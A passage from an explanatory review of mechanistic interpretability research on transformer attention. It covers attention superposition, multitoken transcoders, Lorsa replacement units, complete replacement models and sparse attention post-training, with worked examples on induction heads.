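| Head B | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Both | +2.5 | 0 |

Head A promotes two words and head B suppresses two words, but together they promote only "Sally". A researcher who examined each head separately would miss this.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results that Anthropic published in April 2025, looked for signs of such sharing in an 18-layer model. They used multitoken transcoders, which learn features that can travel between positions. A feature i has an activation z_i(k) at each source position k, and its own mixture of the attention patterns of the original heads,

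P_i(q,k) = Σ_h c_{i,h} A_h(q,k),

where A_h is the pattern of head h and the number c_{i,h} says how much the feature uses that head. The feature then adds Σ_k P_i(q,k) z_i(k) d_i at position q, where d_i is its output direction. The mixture may contain negative numbers, so a single feature could represent the combination of heads A and B.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, because they more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers treated these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

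A higher count of active features is not enough to show that the single head is the wrong unit. Suppose two heads both attend to "Sally" and copy it completely. One feature can describe this if it can use both heads, while the single-head version needs two. The count doubles even though each head can be fully understood by itself. The stray attention in the single-head version is harder to explain by duplication, but the evidence for it comes from the researchers' inspection of examples.

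In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features, which they consider significant evidence of representations that span layers. But value vectors are computed from the residual stream, which carries much of its content from layer to layer. If both layers read the same fact about a token, a joint autoencoder can represent it once, even if their heads use it for different purposes.

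He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained thousands of small units to replace each attention layer of Pythia-160M, then counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for at least 90% of each unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of only about 25% for units that draw on several heads.

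One of their examples could again be duplication. A unit that copies the word "you" is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, and a researcher could recognise this copying in either of them.

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect attention superposition occurs in real language models but have no confirmed example. Luger and Jermyn had also worked on the 2025 publication, which gave evidence that features often draw on several heads. The two publications are compatible because a confirmed example requires more than this. It must be a specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. The heads that jointly determine where to break a line do not count, because each of them is interpretable alone. Researchers have built toy models with attention superposition, but Luger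 and colleagues are not sure that these resemble anything in real heads.

There is therefore stronger evidence that heads often share work than that whole behaviours are spread across heads and cannot be seen in any one of them. Sharing alone matters for research on induction, because a correct explanation of one head can still cover only part of the copying.

### Why matching many words takes many dimensions

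The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. If W_QK has rank 1, the attention score is a product of two numbers, u from the query and v from the key. Such a head can match at most two words with themselves. If "Aunt" has a positive u, the head attends most to the word with the highest v, so "Aunt" must have the highest v to match itself. If "Uncle" has a negative u, it must have the lowest v. A third word can have neither the highest nor the lowest v, so some other word will always score higher.

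With two dimensions, a head could in principle match any number of words by placing them around a circle, but neighbouring words would get almost the same score. If 100 words are evenly spaced and their vectors have length 1, each word scores 1 with itself and 0.998 with its neighbours. The scores would have to be about 4,000 times as large for a match to have the same 8-point lead as in the four-token example. With more dimensions, the words can be farther apart, so smaller scores are enough.

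Experiments also suggest that attention needs more than a few dimensions on the QK side. In experiments with QK diagonalization, Jermyn and colleagues used a single direction for each query feature and each key feature. They could not match the original attention patterns well with far fewer active pairs than a head has dimensions. Roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more did not improve it. The features were often readable, with some matching surnames and others matching words about spatial directions. The researchers suspect that single pairs of directions are the wrong building block, but they could not rule out a fault in the training.

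He et al. gave their units 64 dimensions for queries and keys, as many as the original heads had, and found that performance fell sharply with fewer. Neither result shows how many dimensions a particular job needs. Luger et al. think that most jobs may fit into two to six dimensions, which researchers have managed to interpret in other settings, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Nobody has yet fully explained such a job.

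### Splitting jobs without splitting induction

An ideal replacement for an attention layer would separate unrelated jobs and keep a complicated job whole. Jermyn and colleagues found a training penalty that should have this effect in theory. For each head in a new, much wider layer, the penalty is

(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between ½ and 1,

where ‖W‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

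Suppose β = 0.75 and every direction in use has a singular value of 1. A head that implements two unrelated skip-trigrams has two directions on each side and a penalty of 4^0.75 = 2.8. Two separate heads with one skip-trigram each have a total penalty of 2, so splitting the head lowers the penalty. An induction head that matches three words and copies three words has a penalty of 9^0.75 = 5.2. Splitting its output among three heads would raise the total to 3 × 3^0.75 = 6.8, because each head would have to keep all three matches, so the penalty is lower if the head stays whole.

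The researchers could not train this layer well. They found some heads that implemented skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. They blamed the training and moved on to simpler methods that each address part of the problem.

### Units with one output direction

Three simpler methods learn many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit can write in only one direction, but the methods differ in how they obtain attention patterns.

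| Method | Where the attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The original heads; the autoencoder sees only their combined output |
| Multitoken transcoder | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | New query and key matrices, shared by groups of units |

Giving each unit a single output direction helps with both polysemanticity and superposition. A head that writes information about years in one direction and about long words in another becomes two units, and two heads that jointly promote "Sally" can become one.

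A unit with only one output direction is a poor fit for induction. In the four-token example, the induction head copies any of three words, so its OV matrix has rank 3. A unit that promotes "Sally" cannot promote "smiled" instead when it attends to a different word. Reproducing the head therefore takes three units with the same attention pattern, one for each word. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, describing this one simple rule can take a very long list of units.

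Trained units show this splitting. He et al. found separate Lorsa units for induction on "you", on "ve" (as in "I've"), on last names and on abbreviations. In the multitoken transcoders, many induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads. Such units are convenient for explaining why a model predicted "you" on a particular prompt, but a list of them leaves out the general rule, which also covers combinations that no unit represents.

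Grouping units with similar attention patterns could recover some of the larger jobs. When Jermyn and colleagues tried this, the group sizes formed a smooth distribution with no gap between narrow and broad jobs, whereas they had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction. A method that gave every unit the same larger number of output directions would therefore still be too wide for some jobs and too narrow for others.

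#### What the three methods explain

Attention-output autoencoders are the easiest to train because they need only one token position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues combined them with cross-layer transcoders in attribution graphs, which then showed the layer and position of each attention step. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from them. The autoencoder also cannot explain why the heads attended where they did, because its input is their output.

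Multitoken transcoders show which token a feature comes from and which token it reaches. One feature, for example, attends to surprising items, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can show where information moves without explaining why it moves there.

Lorsa goes further by learning its own queries and keys. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced each layer of 12 heads with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active per token. For the "you" unit, the main query features represent the current token, such as "thank" or "with". The main key features represent "you" and the word before it. Ordinary induction requires the same match, but this unit is limited to copying "you". In a test that scored how well a language model could describe and predict each unit's activity, Lorsa did better than an autoencoder in 6 of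 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and about equally well in 15.

Lorsa's units share query and key matrices in groups of 64. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that it limits how many output directions are active. The group's QK circuit is therefore as high-dimensional as the one it replaces. Lorsa breaks what a head writes into simple pieces, but not how the head chooses where to attend.

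The learned attention patterns may also differ from the original ones. Lorsa is trained to reproduce the layer's output, so a unit could attend to a different token and still write the right information. When He and colleagues trained the query and key matrices from a random start, the units left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the original matrices were kept fixed. They conclude that the new matrices capture something the original ones do not. Because the difference is small, a researcher could also keep the model's own attention and lose little accuracy.

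Dividing a layer into smaller units can also reveal how they work together. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", one Lorsa unit responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Each unit's role can be understood on its own, but all three are needed to identify the number as 36.

The main gap for induction is the connection between layers. In the 2025 version of their work, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa units that interact through Q- or K-composition, which is how a previous-token head directs an induction head. The conference version by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reports clean circuits across a whole toy transformer in an early attempt to replace all its parts. It also describes induction heads that match characters within tokens.

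### Complete replacement models

Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B come from what OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, calls a complete replacement model, which combines Lorsa units for attention with transcoders for the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists the release date as April 2026.

These graphs show which features contributed to a unit's attention, which the "Aunt Sally" graph did not, and anyone can generate one for a new prompt. But the difficulties with the units remain, because an explanation of a unit's attention applies to the original model only if the unit attends for the same reasons as the original heads. Reconstruction errors can also build up across layers, as Kamath and colleagues found when they tried attention replacements in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A better test of complete replacement models would be whether they can predict how the original model's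 attention changes on new prompts.

### Training the model to attend less

Instead of finding better units in a finished model, researchers can change the model so that it is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of existing models while penalising connections between tokens. They gave each pair of positions a gate G(q,k) that is either 0 or 1, so that a head's output becomes

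output(q) = Σ_k G(q,k) A(q,k) W_OV x_k.

A gate is open with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where the score s is the dot product of the query and key. With a score of 8 the gate is almost always open, with 0 it is open half the time, and with −8 it is almost always closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit. The method automatically puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the limit, and closes more gates when the loss is below it.

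The gates change what an attention score means. Under softmax alone, adding the same amount to all of a query's scores has no effect, but with gates it can open or close them. A head can also move no information, because the weights left after gating need not add up to one. Positions still compete for weight, because softmax runs over all of them before the gates apply. A position with a closed gate can therefore take weight from the others.

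GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its connections. On the 64-token texts used in training, that is fewer than ten of the 2,080 possible connections per head. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%. The chosen limits allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo. An increase of 0.04 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 4%.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible for copying in GPT-2. The prompt was a sequence of letters followed by the same sequence without its last letter, which the model had to supply. They ranked the heads by patching each one separately, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse model needed 9. In the sparse model, these heads also had clearer induction patterns, with each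 token attending to a single earlier position.

Across several other tasks, including indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In their attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge between two features took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Because closed gates contribute exactly nothing, computing one graph took minutes instead of hours.

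In one case, the sparse GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from features for "large" to the answer, whereas the original model needed more than forty. The keys of these five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large". This broadly agrees with the French example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although there the "opposite" features acted through the queries.

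These results are strong evidence that a model can make its predictions with far fewer attention connections, but weaker evidence about how the original model works, because the extra training can replace one method with another. Draye and colleagues illustrate this with small models trained to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spreads information across all positions, while the sparse one first attends to the digits it has to add, then to the carried digit only when there is one. Both give the right answers, but an explanation of the sparse model would not describe the ordinary one.

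Sparse attention helps most directly with duplicated or scattered work, as the drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests. But the penalty counts connections, so it does not discourage a head from having several jobs. The line-width head could handle years, long words and line breaks in turn while attending to only one token each time. A single connection can also depend on a match in many dimensions, as it does when a copying head has to distinguish thousands of words.
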